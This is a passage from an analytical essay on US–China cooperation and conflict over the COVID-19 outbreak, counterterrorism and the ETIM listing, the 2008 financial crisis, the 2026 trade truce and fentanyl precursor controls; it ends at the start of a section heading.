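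Nobody published the sequence until January 11, when Zhang's team posted it on an open website. The China CDC and two other groups released theirs later the same day. According to *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020), an Associated Press investigation in the Los Angeles Times, WHO officials were privately frustrated even as the organization publicly thanked China for sharing the genome "immediately". China also took at least two weeks to provide detailed patient data, according to Health Policy Watch's summary of the findings, *WHO Officials Faced ‘Considerable Frustration’ With China’s Delays*.

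In mid-January China's leaders privately concluded that they probably faced a pandemic and ordered preparations, but they did not warn the public for six days. *China didn't warn public of likely coronavirus pandemic for 6 key days* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2020) attributes this new assessment in part to a confirmed case in Thailand, which Chinese officials could not keep quiet. On January 20 China confirmed that the virus spread between people and switched on the national system for reporting cases. It closed off Wuhan on January 23, after about five million people had left.

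China had still not answered Redfield's offer of a team. A WHO group briefly visited Wuhan on January 20 and 21, but in early February The New York Times (2020) reported that China had not accepted offers of help from either the CDC or the WHO. Hostility to Washington therefore does not fully explain why China had not accepted them. On February 14 the US health secretary, Alex Azar, said that the Americans still had no permission to send a team.

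Two American experts entered China on February 16 as members of a WHO mission, 41 days after Redfield's letter. At least one of them could not go to Wuhan, according to a House Foreign Affairs Committee document (2020) that is fiercely critical of both China and the WHO. By the end of the mission on February 24, China had reported more than 75,000 cases.

In May, Redfield told Congress that contact between scientists had been "very good", but that this was "different than the broader government level", according to the South China Morning Post's *US CDC had ‘very good interaction’ with China after coronavirus outbreak* (2020). The two directors had worked together for years, so they had reason to trust each other and could call each other directly. This allowed Gao to pass on a warning in private, but he could not admit a foreign team to Wuhan.

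Still, the response was much faster than in 2003. Chinese officials played down COVID-19 for about 20 days, compared with two and a half months for SARS, and scientists identified the virus within weeks. Bouey gives much of the credit to social media and to better Chinese laboratories, which American training had helped build. But the new virus spread far more easily than SARS, so even a 20-day delay was too long.

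### The origins dispute and the WHO

The most routine exchanges had survived the trade war. Emails published by U.S. Right to Know (2025) show that on October 28, 2019, officials at several American agencies were still receiving a regular summary of bird flu in China. It listed 1,565 human infections with H7N9 and 615 deaths since the virus appeared. The origin of COVID-19, unlike that of H7N9, became a dispute over blame almost immediately. Trump called it the "Chinese virus", and his secretary of state accused Beijing of censoring doctors and journalists.

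The search for the origin had run into trouble inside China even earlier. On January 6, the day of Redfield's letter, health officials in Beijing closed the laboratory of a scientist who had sequenced the virus, according to an Associated Press investigation in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). The investigation found that political and scientific infighting in China had frozen the search as much as accusations from abroad had. In 2024 the authorities were still closing laboratories, forcing out foreign scientists and barring Chinese researchers from leaving the country. A WHO team visited Wuhan in early 2021, but that July China rejected the plan for a second phase of the inquiry. Without the early records, outsiders are unlikely to establish whether the virus came from an animal market or a laboratory.

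The two countries also competed over vaccines. In 2009 they had shared information that helped both make an H1N1 vaccine. In 2021 each promoted its own COVID-19 vaccines abroad, and neither approved the other's for general use at home.

The United States also turned against the WHO, through which the two countries had often worked. Trump accused the WHO of being under China's control and gave notice of withdrawal in July 2020. Biden cancelled the withdrawal on his first day in office, in January 2021. Trump ordered a new withdrawal on the first day of his second term, and the United States left in January 2026. By then, fentanyl was the health problem on the US and Chinese presidents' agenda.

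### Why the country of origin has reason to hide an outbreak

Reliable information can help countries cooperate against outbreaks, but SARS and COVID-19 show that it has to come from the country where the outbreak starts, and that country may be better off withholding it.

Suppose an official learns of a cluster of pneumonia cases that has a one in twenty chance of becoming an epidemic. Reporting it would prevent the epidemic but cost the province 10 in lost trade and travel. An epidemic would cost the province 100 and the rest of the world 1,000. The province's expected loss from silence is 5, half the cost of reporting, so the official says nothing, even though the expected loss for the province and the rest of the world together is 55. Because no epidemic follows nineteen times out of twenty, the official's experience will usually encourage silence the next time.

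A country that reports an outbreak risks travel restrictions and economic losses. In April 2003 the WHO advised people not to visit Hong Kong and Guangdong, its first such advice in 55 years, and SARS took an estimated 0.7 percentage points off China's economic output that year. On January 31, 2020, Trump barred entry to most foreigners who had recently been in China. Five days later Jennifer Nuzzo, an epidemiologist at Johns Hopkins University, told a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing that this was "effectively penalizing" China for reporting its cases and could make other countries less open about their own outbreaks. She also doubted that the ban would keep the virus out. But a government with frightened citizens will find it hard to keep its borders open, and other governments know this when they decide whether to report.

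Officials may hide outbreaks more to protect their careers than to protect their province's economy. Huang explains that Chinese officials depend on their superiors for promotion and so have reason to hide bad news from them. Beijing's city government concealed the extent of SARS from the national leadership as well as from the public. The threat of punishment can make concealment worse. During the campaign against SARS, superiors made local officials sign pledges of personal responsibility for cases in their areas, which gave them a strong reason to lie about new cases. Reported cases fell soon after leaders demanded fewer.

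Huang adds that officials in any country would feel some of the same pressure. In late February 2020, senior American health officials were increasingly alarmed by the virus while Trump was publicly playing it down. But American journalists and opposition politicians could challenge him openly, whereas Jiang had to rely on a foreign magazine.

One remedy is a side payment. In the example, the official would report the cluster if the province received more than 5 in compensation for doing so. The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO members adopted in May 2025, contains a bargain of this kind. Countries are to share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens quickly, and in return manufacturers that use them are to set aside some of the resulting vaccines and medicines for the WHO to distribute. The members left the detailed terms to a later annex. The United States, home to several of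 the largest vaccine makers, had already withdrawn from the negotiations.

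## Counterterrorism after September 11, 2001

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US and Chinese governments both said that terrorism threatened them, and they worked together against it for several years without agreeing on who the terrorists were. Doctors in every country can test for the same virus, even if a government hides an outbreak, but no such test exists for terrorists.

### What China offered

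Relations had been tense since a US and a Chinese military plane collided near Hainan in April 2001. On the night of the attacks, President George W. Bush told his advisers that they had a "great opportunity" to engage Russia and China. The next day, Chinese President Jiang Zemin promised to cooperate, and that month China voted with the rest of the UN Security Council for two resolutions against terrorism. *U.S.-China Counterterrorism Cooperation* (Kan 2010), a study for Congress, describes the cooperation that followed.

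American and Chinese counterterrorism officials met in Washington in September 2001 and in Beijing in December, and agreed to meet twice a year. In February 2002 China approved an FBI office at the American embassy, which the United States had long wanted. The two governments began regular talks on terrorist finance in May. China also treated people and groups on the American sanctions list the same way as those on the UN list, according to the U.S. State Department's *Patterns of Global Terrorism 2002* (2003). This was a concession, because only the UN list binds other countries.

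Cooperation extended to port security in July 2003, when China agreed to join the Container Security Initiative. Under this program, American customs officers at foreign ports examine cargo lists and choose which containers to inspect before they leave for the United States. A team began work in Shanghai in April 2005. That November the two governments agreed to install equipment at Chinese ports to detect nuclear and other radioactive material.

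Most of the other cooperation was information sharing, and American officials disagreed about its value. In December 2002 James Kelly, the State Department's senior official for East Asia, said that the two countries were sharing information "to an unprecedented extent". But in April of that year, the admiral in charge of American forces in the Pacific and the general running the war in Afghanistan had said that China's intelligence was not specific enough, especially compared with what the Philippines, Singapore and Malaysia provided. China took no part in the fighting, and the United States did not ask for bases there or the use of its airspace.

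The fight against a common enemy had also brought American troops near China's western border, and to Chinese leaders this looked like encirclement. In July 2005 the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a group comprising China, Russia and four Central Asian states, called for a deadline for the coalition to leave its bases in member states.

### The case against the East Turkestan Islamic Movement

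That border region is Xinjiang, home of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim, Turkic-speaking people. Many of them call it East Turkestan, and some want independence. In the 1990s there were protests, harsh crackdowns and several bombings in the region, including those of three buses in Urumqi, the regional capital, in February 1997.

Before September 11, 2001, Chinese officials usually played down the threat of terrorism. An official journal stated in 1998 that China had no terrorist organisations. On September 2, 2001, Xinjiang's party secretary declared that the situation there was better than ever, as Representative Bill Delahunt recalled at the House Committee on Foreign Affairs hearing *Exploring the Nature of Uighur Nationalism* (2009).

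In January 2002 the Chinese government issued a paper that reclassified dozens of violent episodes as terrorist incidents. Many had been unknown to the public until then, according to the SOAS China Institute's *The Politics of Naming Xinjiang Violence as Terrorism (I)* (2021). The government linked the groups it blamed to Osama bin Laden. It denied that it had "taken advantage of any opportunity to institute suppression", as quoted in Dawn's *Beijing defends crackdown* (2002).

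The United States at first resisted this account. In December 2001 Francis Taylor, the State Department's counterterrorism coordinator, said in Beijing that some people from western China had joined al-Qaeda in Afghanistan, but that Washington did not regard "East Turkestan" forces as terrorists. On August 26, 2002, Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage announced in Beijing that the United States had listed one such group, the East Turkestan Islamic Movement (ETIM). The UN added ETIM to its list on September 11, 2002, at the request of the United States, China, Afghanistan and Kyrgyzstan.

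The U.S. Treasury Department's *Press Statement on the UN Designation of The Eastern Turkistan Islamic Movement* presents the American case, and the UN Security Council's summary, *Eastern Turkistan Islamic Movement*, presents the UN's. The Security Council later extended its summary to cover events up to 2009. The table sets the two documents' main claims beside evidence collected by Kan and by Delahunt's committee.

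| Claim | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| ETIM reportedly committed over 200 attacks and killed at least 162 people between 1990 and 2001 (Treasury) | China's paper gave the same figures for "East Turkistan" forces in general |
| Al-Qaeda paid for the group and trained its members (Treasury and UN) | ETIM's leader denied taking its money; his deputy later said bin Laden let some Uyghurs train but did not back their cause |
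| Members planned to attack the US embassy in Kyrgyzstan (Treasury and UN) | No attack took place; Kyrgyzstan's foreign minister pointed to a Uyghur found with a map of embassies |
| Members caused an explosion in the city of Hetian in March 1999 (UN) | China's own paper of 2002 listed no bombings after 1998 |

ETIM did exist. Its leader, Hasan Mahsum, gave an interview in 2002, and one of the Uyghurs the Americans captured said he had seen Mahsum at a camp in Afghanistan. But Kan found no mention of ETIM before 2000, and no group of that name had claimed responsibility for any of the violence of the 1990s. The evidence is much more consistent with a small band of exiles who wanted to fight China than with an organisation behind 200 attacks.

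The State Department listed ETIM under an executive order that freezes the assets of people who commit or support terrorism anywhere. This was easier than naming it a "foreign terrorist organization", a separate category that includes al-Qaeda, because the department would then have had to show that ETIM threatened Americans or national security.

### Whether the listing was a trade

In August 2002 the Bush administration was also seeking support against Iraq, and China could veto any Security Council resolution. Human rights groups and some American allies suspected that Washington had listed ETIM to win Chinese support in the Council, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Relations with Central Asian States and Problems with Terrorism*. Armitage gave the suspicion some support when he said on the same visit that Washington was grateful for China's help at the Security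 Council. Carpenter (2002), in *America Helps China Crack Down on Domestic 'Enemies'*, saw the listing more broadly, as a present to help repair relations.

Kelly insisted that the United States took the step on the basis of American evidence and "not as a concession to the PRC". Randall Schriver, who had been Armitage's chief of staff, gave a fuller defence at the 2009 hearing. He said that China had asked the United States to list many other groups and supplied "reams and reams of information" about one of them, but that American officials thought the material unreliable and refused. They also kept criticising repression in Xinjiang, and Bush turned down a personal request from Hu Jintao, Jiang's successor, to hand over the Uyghurs held at Guantánamo Bay. Schriver was hardly a neutral witness, since he was by then a partner in Armitage's consulting firm, but the United States did refuse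 these requests.

They show that Washington was not prepared to give Beijing everything it asked for, but the one listing could still have been political, since a government that wants a favour need not grant every request. The timing is also inconclusive. Between Taylor's statement and Armitage's, Kyrgyzstan had deported two suspected ETIM members over the alleged embassy plot, so Washington had a new security reason to act as well as a diplomatic one. We can at least rule out that the listing was made in exchange for the FBI office, because China had approved the office six months earlier.

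An explicit bargain is therefore unproven, but there is better evidence that American officials lowered their standard of proof. The Treasury attributed to a single group a total that China had given for a whole movement, and Delahunt asked why at the 2009 hearing. Officials who badly needed China to refuse or consent on other matters had little reason to check its figures closely.

### The Uyghurs at Guantánamo Bay

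The United States held 22 Uyghurs at its military prison in Cuba. At least 18 had fled from Afghanistan to Pakistan during the American bombing in late 2001. Pakistanis welcomed them, lured them into a mosque and handed them to the US military. Delahunt said the Pakistanis received $5,000 for each man.

China wanted the Uyghur detainees back. In January 2002 its foreign ministry called Uyghurs captured in the war "East Turkestan terrorists", according to Amnesty International's *China's Anti-Terrorism Legislation and Repression in the Xinjiang Uighur Autonomous Region* (2002). The United States did not return the men, but it let Chinese officials question them at Guantánamo Bay, reportedly in September 2002. The Justice Department's inspector general told Congress in 2008 that American interrogators had helped by waking detainees every 15 minutes the night before. The detainees said that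 the Americans also gave the Chinese officials personal files on them and their families. Delahunt and a Republican colleague, Dana Rohrabacher, later asked to interview the same prisoners, but the Defense Department refused.

By late 2003 the department had reportedly decided that it could release 15 of the men: five who had been detained only because of where they were, and ten low-risk prisoners whose enemy was the Chinese government, not the United States.

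In June 2008 a federal appeals court threw out the military's finding that a detainee, Huzaifa Parhat, was an enemy combatant. The military had classed him as one because he was affiliated with ETIM and ETIM was associated with al-Qaeda. The court found that the evidence linking ETIM to al-Qaeda came from classified documents that did not identify their sources. Parhat argued that several of the key statements came from the Chinese government. If he was right, the United States had received Chinese allegations through an exchange of intelligence and presented them as its own evidence.

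That September the Justice Department stopped treating any of the remaining Uyghurs as enemy combatants, but the government had nowhere to send them. Officials would not return them to China, where they might face torture or execution, and Congress barred the use of funds to release them in the United States. The State Department approached more than 100 countries about taking them. Albania had taken five men in 2006 and refused China's immediate demand for their extradition. Bermuda, Palau and Switzerland took another twelve in 2009 and 2010. Five were still at Guantánamo in July 2010, more than eight years after their capture.

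### From separatists to a whole society

China had used force against Uyghur separatism long before 2001. Afterwards, its language changed, and so did the range of people its officials could accuse. China and its Central Asian neighbours had already grouped terrorism, separatism and religious extremism together as the "three evil forces", which put peaceful campaigners for independence in the same category as people who bomb buses.

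In December 2003 China's police ministry published its first list of wanted terrorists, which named eleven people and four organisations. One of the organisations was the East Turkestan Islamic Movement (ETIM), whose leader headed the list although Pakistani troops had killed him in October. Another, the World Uyghur Youth Congress, merged into the World Uyghur Congress in 2004. The merged group held its 2009 assembly in the US Capitol's visitor centre, where six members of the US Congress spoke.

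Beijing also pressed other governments to return Uyghurs who had fled, calling them terrorists. Washington called them asylum seekers, and by late 2009 the two governments were working against each other over them. That December, Cambodia deported 20 of them over American objections, and Washington suspended a shipment of 200 military trucks and trailers in response.

Chinese officials applied the terrorism label unevenly. In 1997 they used it for bombings in Xinjiang but not for those in Beijing and near Guangzhou. In July 2009, fighting between Uyghurs and Han Chinese, the country's majority, killed 192 people in Urumqi. The authorities blamed Rebiya Kadeer, an exiled businesswoman in Washington, and linked her to terrorism, but the courts convicted rioters of ordinary violent crimes.

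The attacks of 2013 and 2014 gave Beijing a much stronger case. In October 2013, a car drove into a crowd beside Tiananmen Square. In March 2014, attackers with knives killed more than two dozen people at a railway station in Kunming, far from Xinjiang, and in May bombs killed dozens at a market in Urumqi. Any government would have faced pressure to respond to such killings. Chinese officials blamed separatists from Xinjiang and said the state had to stop the violence at its source by punishing militants and retraining people whom extremists might recruit.

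China's response went far beyond the attackers. It began a new "strike hard" campaign in 2014, and from 2017 it sent people to what it called vocational training centres. The U.S. State Department's *Country Report on Terrorism 2023* puts the number detained at more than one million. In a summary of ETIM's activity since 2007, the UN had estimated that the group had about 200 members. More Uyghurs later fought in Syria, but no plausible count of militants comes close to the number of detainees. In August 2022 the UN human rights office found a "pattern of large-scale arbitrary detention" and blamed it partly on China's vague definition of extremism. Beijing denies any abuse and says the centres exist to combat separatism and militancy.

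Sean Roberts, an anthropologist who has long studied the Uyghurs, argues that Beijing helped create the threat it described. His book *The War on the Uyghurs* calls this a "self-fulfilling prophecy", according to the LSE's *Book Review* (2021). The government treated a weak movement as a global terrorist threat, and its repression drove some Uyghurs to violence, which it then used to justify more repression. The order of events fits his argument, since Kan found no reported bombing in Xinjiang between 1997 and August 2008. But the war in Syria also gave militants a place to train and fight, and would have done so whatever Beijing's policy. Martin Wayne, who wrote a book on China's campaign, concluded instead that Xinjiang faced a real threat of insurgency.

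### The delisting in 2020

The American listing outlasted most of the cooperation that accompanied it. President Obama called for "continued" intelligence-sharing in July 2009, so the exchange survived a change of government. But the U.S. State Department's *Country Reports on Terrorism 2013* (2014) described it as "marginal" by 2013, with little reciprocity. Reuters' *U.S. says looking at more counter-terrorism cooperation with China* (2016) reported that the United States was still looking for ways to expand it in July 2016. The United States also complained that China provided too little information about the incidents it called terrorism.

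In October 2020 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo removed ETIM from the Terrorist Exclusion List, which keeps members of listed groups out of the United States. The State Department said that for more than a decade it had seen "no credible evidence that ETIM continues to exist", according to Radio Free Asia's *US Drops ETIM From Terror List, Weakening China's Pretext For Xinjiang Crackdown*. China's foreign ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction and resolute opposition", Liu reported in the South China Morning Post.

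Part of this dispute is about names. Uyghur militants had long called themselves the Turkistan Islamic Party, which had fighters in Syria and which Kan treats as apparently another name for ETIM. The State Department could be right that nothing called ETIM survived, even if Beijing was right that armed militants with similar aims did. The timing of the listing and the delisting was also convenient for Washington. It listed the group while it was courting Beijing and dropped it in the year when officials in each country were blaming the other for the pandemic, although the thin evidence about the 1990s had been available throughout.

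Little bilateral work now remains. For 2023, the State Department described one continuing joint programme, which screens shipping containers in Hong Kong. The Hong Kong government does not otherwise work bilaterally with Washington on terrorism. China still belongs to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international rules against money laundering and terrorist finance, but that work is multilateral.

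### One word, two definitions

Both governments recognised terrorism as a threat, and each had a genuine one in mind. Under Bush's executive order, terrorism meant violent or dangerous acts apparently intended to intimidate civilians or coerce a government. China's "three evil forces" covered such acts and a great deal of peaceful dissent as well. The two definitions overlapped in a few armed groups, and cooperation was possible there. (They overlapped almost completely for Somali pirates, and "AI safety" could hide a similar gap.)

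Beijing could use the results of cooperation on shared interests for purposes Washington did not share. Washington listed one group and refused to list the others, but Chinese officials could then describe activists abroad as members of the listed group. Bush had warned Jiang in October 2001 that the war on terrorism "must never be an excuse to persecute minorities", and Armitage asked China to respect Uyghurs' rights when he announced the listing. Neither man said China would face a penalty if it did not comply. The United States could have withdrawn the listing as a penalty, but it did not do so until three years after the mass detentions began.

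American officials also depended on China for evidence, because outsiders could not investigate freely in Xinjiang. In June 2007, almost five years after the FBI's attaché arrived in Beijing, a senior FBI official said the bureau was still assessing whether China's claims about the terrorist threat were valid. In the CFC-11 case, scientists could measure the gas from South Korea and Japan, but nobody could check from abroad whether a man arrested in Urumqi had planned a bombing or complained about a mosque closing.

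It is uncertain how much harm the listing did. Clarke (2008), in *China's War on Terror in Xinjiang*, thought it had done much to obscure what was happening there. Roberts told Congress it had helped China escape international criticism. But China had held mass sentencing rallies in Xinjiang in the 1990s without American approval, and the mass detentions began fifteen years after the listing, when Washington's endorsement mattered less to a much stronger China. The listing probably made repression easier for Beijing, at least in the early years, without causing it.

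## The 2008 financial crisis

American and Chinese officials could not agree on who was a terrorist, but in 2008 they could all see that markets were falling. American house prices had dropped, borrowers were defaulting on their mortgages, and on September 15 the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt. Over the next year both governments did much of what the world economy needed, though each would have done most of it without the other.

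### What each country stood to lose

China depended on foreign customers. According to *China and the Global Financial Crisis* (Morrison 2009), a study for Congress, net exports supplied a third of China's growth in 2007, and foreign trade employed more than 80 million people. In February 2009, its exports were 25.7 percent lower than a year earlier. The government estimated that 20 million migrant workers had lost their jobs in 2008, and it regarded rapid growth as essential to social stability.

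China had also lent the United States a great deal of money. To keep the yuan cheap, its central bank bought dollars and invested many of them in American securities. By June 2008 China held $1,205 billion of these securities, second only to Japan, according to the US Treasury. About $522 billion was in long-term Treasury bonds and $527 billion was in the bonds of agencies such as Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy home loans from banks and sell bonds to pay for them. Investors assumed that the US government would repay the agency bonds if the issuers could not, but it had not explicitly guaranteed them.

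The US government was about to borrow hundreds of billions of dollars, so it needed China to keep lending. China made more than a third of all new foreign purchases of Treasury securities in the year to January 2009. But China could not easily have put pressure on the US by selling its bonds. If selling a fifth of its agency bonds had pushed their price down by 10 percent, China would have lost about $42 billion on the rest.

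### The Russian proposal

In the summer of 2008 investors began to doubt that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could survive their losses. Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, called Chinese officials regularly because he feared that they would dump the two companies' bonds, as he recalls in the BBC's *Russia 'planned Wall Street bear raid'*. When members of Congress attacked his request for emergency powers, he assured China's central bank that this was "political theatre" and that he would get the powers, though he was less certain than he sounded. According to The Japan Times (2015), Vice-Premier Wang Qishan, an old friend of Paulson's, and central bank governor Zhou Xiaochuan told him that China would not sell its American bonds but would not buy more until others did.

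Paulson says an unnamed senior person then told him that Russia had proposed to China that they sell their agency bonds together. A large sale would have made it more expensive for the two companies to borrow and might have forced Washington to rescue them. It could also have hurt many other firms, because banks used the bonds to secure short-term loans and would have had to put up more collateral as prices fell. Russia reportedly made the proposal during the Beijing Olympics that August, the month it went to war with Georgia, and Paulson says China refused.

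The story rests on one man's account of a private conversation. Russian officials denied it, according to Reason's *From Russia With Love*, and China's foreign ministry denied ever discussing such a sale with another country, according to HousingWire's *China denies discussing dumping US mortgage bonds*. These denials are weak evidence, since neither government would have wanted to admit it. Daniel Drezner, an American political scientist, warned against reading too much into the story before all the facts were known, according to RealClearWorld (2010).

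China did sell some of its bonds. Steil and Walker, in *The Dangers of Debt*, calculate that it sold nearly $50 billion of agency debt between June and the end of 2008, while Russia sold $170 billion over the whole year. They argue that the selling worsened the credit crunch. But China's sales were less than a tenth of its holdings, and some may have come after September 7, when the US government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. China seems to have cut its risk gradually, as a cautious investor would, and avoided starting a panic that would have cost it much more.

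The American rescue also protected China's money. The Washington Times (2009) reported that Paulson effectively put the government behind the agencies' debts "at the behest of China". If so, the promise was partly a side payment to China, but Washington would have had to make it anyway to keep American mortgage lending going.

### Two stimulus plans

On November 5, 2008, China's cabinet approved an investment plan of 4 trillion yuan ($586 billion), to be completed by the end of 2010. In *Understanding the Chinese Stimulus Package*, the economist Barry Naughton describes the total as a very big, vague number. It included 1 trillion yuan that the government had already set aside for rebuilding after that year's Sichuan earthquake.

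The plan nevertheless had a huge effect, mainly through the banks. In a secret document, the Communist Party told officials to speed up investment and loosen credit, and county governments met within days to choose projects to propose. Within a month, 18 provinces had asked for projects worth 25 trillion yuan, over 80 percent of China's annual output. Estimates of the stimulus's size depend on what is counted. The table combines Naughton's figures with those in the Australian Treasury's *China's stimulus package* (2011).

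| Measure of China's stimulus | Trillion yuan |
|---|---|
| Announced plan | 4.0 |
| Share the central government agreed to pay | 1.18 |
| Genuinely new measures, as estimated by the IMF | about 2 |
| New bank loans in the first quarter of 2009 | 4.6 |
| New bank loans in all of 2009 | 9.6 |

The United States set up a $700 billion fund to rescue its banks in October 2008, and in February 2009 Obama signed a $787 billion stimulus law, worth about 5.4 percent of annual output. China's plan was larger relative to its economy, but its official budget balance worsened by only about 2 percent of output, compared with nearly 7 percent in the United States. China's local governments did most of the borrowing, through companies that kept the debt off the governments' books. Bai, Hsieh and Song (2017), in *The Long Shadow of China's Fiscal Expansion*, found that these companies kept spending about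 10 percent of China's output each year after the stimulus ended, increasingly on essentially commercial projects.

### How much was coordination

The leaders of the G20, a group of the largest rich and developing economies, held their first meeting on November 14 and 15, 2008, in Washington. They promised not to raise new trade barriers for twelve months. In London the following April, they extended the promise to the end of 2010 and announced $1.1 trillion in support, much of it for the IMF to lend to countries in trouble. That September, in Pittsburgh, they made the G20 their main forum for economic cooperation. This gave China a place it had never had in the G7, an older group of rich countries.

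The promise on trade carried no penalty, and members soon broke it. In March 2009 the World Bank reported that 17 of the 20 members had introduced measures restricting trade. The American stimulus law favoured American steel for public works, and two weeks before the Pittsburgh summit Obama imposed a 35 percent tariff on Chinese tyres. But no tariff war like that of the 1930s followed. World trade fell by about 12 percent in 2009 and grew by about 14 percent in 2010.

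Governments may need to coordinate a stimulus because people spend some of the money on imports. Suppose a plan costs a country 100 and brings benefits of 90 at home and 20 in the other country. Neither country would act alone, but if both act, each gains 10. But if the benefit at home is 130, each will act whatever the other does, so a summit changes little.

China looks much more like the second case. Its cabinet approved the plan nine days before the leaders met, when factories were already laying off workers. In September, Premier Wen Jiabao had said that keeping China's own economy growing steadily would be "our greatest contribution to the world economy". Beijing may have announced the plan on November 9 partly to impress the other leaders, but that would explain the timing of the announcement better than the spending itself.

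It is harder to tell whether China coordinated with other countries on interest rates. On October 8, 2008, the Federal Reserve and five other central banks announced a joint cut. China's central bank cut its rate the same day but did not join their statement. It may have known about the joint cut in advance, or it may have been responding to the same bad news.

Drezner argues in *The System Worked* (2014) that international institutions did their job. Trade and output recovered far faster than they had after 1929, governments kept their markets mostly open, and China broadly supported the existing rules. Eric Helleiner, a Canadian political economist, doubts in *The Status Quo Crisis* (2014) that the G20 deserves much of the credit. He thinks governments chose their stimulus plans for domestic reasons, and that the dollars the Federal Reserve lent to foreign central banks mattered more. China's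 central bank did not receive any of these loans.

Helleiner is more convincing on the stimulus plans, but Drezner has a good case on what governments refrained from doing. China did not dump its US bonds, and neither country closed its market to the other. This restraint was the most valuable part of their cooperation, and the part that the G20 and Paulson's phone calls could plausibly have influenced.

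### Why it was an easier case

The crisis hurt both countries within weeks. Chinese factories were already losing orders, so officials did not have to trust a forecast for 2100, as they did with ozone. Each government would also have quickly hurt itself by harming the other. China would have lost export sales and the value of the bonds it held, and the United States would have lost a major lender.

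A few people could act quickly and in private. Central banks can cut interest rates in a day without a legislative vote. The bank rescue needed one, and share prices plunged when the House of Representatives rejected the first version on September 29. Paulson and Wang already knew each other well, partly through a regular economic dialogue that Paulson had started in 2006. Zhou's central bank managed the bonds, whereas George Gao, the director of China's disease agency, could not let a foreign team into Wuhan on his own authority in January 2020, even though he and his American counterpart trusted each other.

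US–China relations were fairly good in 2008, and China looked less threatening than it does now because its economy was only about a third the size of America's. In October, Bush approved about $6.5 billion in arms sales to Taiwan, and China cancelled military exchanges in protest, but it still hosted the next round of the economic dialogue that December. China suspended climate talks over Taiwan in 2022, but stopping the financial talks in 2008 would have endangered its own money and exports.

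### From currency quarrels to the trade war

The gratitude was brief. In March 2009 Wen said he was "a little bit worried" about China's American assets, and Zhou called for a new international reserve currency to replace the dollar. Americans blamed their trade deficit on the cheap yuan, which China had held almost fixed against the dollar since mid-2008 and let rise only slowly from June 2010. That September the House passed a bill allowing tariffs in response to undervalued currencies, but the Senate did not pass it. China rejected an American proposal for numerical limits on trade imbalances that autumn. When the Federal Reserve decided to buy $600 billion in bonds to support the American recovery, Chinese officials complained that this would weaken the dollar.

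Once the emergency had passed, the governments' interests diverged. Both had wanted to avoid a depression, but correcting the trade imbalance between the two countries meant deciding whose exporters would lose business.

The talks survived the change from Bush to Obama. In 2009 Obama and Hu combined Paulson's dialogue with a diplomatic one to form the Strategic and Economic Dialogue. Senior ministers met every year for eight rounds, the last in Beijing in June 2016. Trump replaced it with a new format whose economic talks met once, in July 2017, and produced no joint statement. In 2018 he imposed tariffs on Chinese goods.

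In September 2023 the US Treasury and its Chinese counterparts set up two working groups, one on economic policy and one on finance. The finance group came closest to preparing for another crisis like the one in 2008. In August 2024 its members exchanged letters on how to stay in contact during financial stress. After Trump returned to office in 2025, tariffs dominated the talks between the Treasury and its counterparts, but these talks also became the main channel for discussing AI.

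### The truce

The Busan truce was due to expire on November 10, 2026, but on September 23 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced its extension to January 10, 2027, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). He said China was buying the soybeans it had promised but falling short on other farm goods.

According to Reuters' *China Extends US Trade Truce by Two Months* (2026), the measures China agreed to leave suspended include most of its extra tariff, some export controls on critical minerals, special port fees for American-linked ships and measures against 27 American firms. Washington extended its own suspensions of measures against China's maritime industry and of wider export controls, according to Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times.

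The two governments have also created a Board of Trade, which Trump and Xi agreed on in Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reports that in September the presidents endorsed an arrangement to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods. Reuters puts the two-way total at $60 billion and says the plan was still not final in November. A working group on agriculture is to meet by the end of the year, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026).

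When Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on November 19, he said the Board of Trade had brought "greater balance" (Renshaw and Singh, 2026, *Trump says Board of Trade has brought 'greater balance' to US-China ties*). But the two sides remain divided over AI chips and export controls, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). American courts have struck down Trump's emergency tariffs, including those over fentanyl, and his administration plans to replace them under another law. Beijing has said it may adjust its own tariffs in response.

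In 2008, the United States and China faced losses that neither had set out to inflict, and each could help the other by protecting itself. The tariff truce, by contrast, limits harm that the two governments do to each other deliberately. Because tariffs are meant to hurt the other side, each government removes them only in return for concessions, and either can bring them back when the truce expires.

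## Fentanyl and its precursor chemicals

The United States imposed one of its tariffs on Chinese goods as a penalty over fentanyl, a hospital painkiller so strong that a few milligrams can kill. Illegal fentanyl has killed tens of thousands of Americans a year. China has had no comparable epidemic, but its companies sell many of the chemicals that traffickers need to make the drug. Beijing has therefore been able to offer its help, withdraw it and offer it again as its relations with Washington changed.

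### From Chinese chemicals to American users

Companies in China make precursors, the chemicals used to make fentanyl, and have advertised them widely online. Mexican criminal groups buy the precursors, make fentanyl in secret laboratories and smuggle it into the United States, where dealers dilute it. Canadian traffickers mostly import precursors and make the drug in Canada (Petrova, 2026, *Sudden drop in fentanyl overdose deaths linked to Biden-era global supply shock*). Advertisers, shippers and money launderers in different countries connect these stages, so an official who sees one sale often cannot tell that the chemical is going to a drug laboratory.

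Many precursors have lawful uses, so governments usually list them and restrict their sale instead of banning them. Traffickers respond by changing how they make the drug. If a government controls the chemical needed for the last step, a laboratory can buy that chemical's ingredients and make it itself. CCTV News' *禁毒合作写入成果共识，中美还可以做更多事* (2026), a commentary from China's state broadcaster, describes this practice. Some traffickers also combine several ordinary chemicals and ship them abroad for processing.

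Each extra production step takes money and skill, so listing a chemical hinders traffickers somewhat even if they switch to another one. But as they move further upstream, the chemicals they use tend to have more lawful buyers, which makes the unlawful buyers harder to identify.

### An unequal danger

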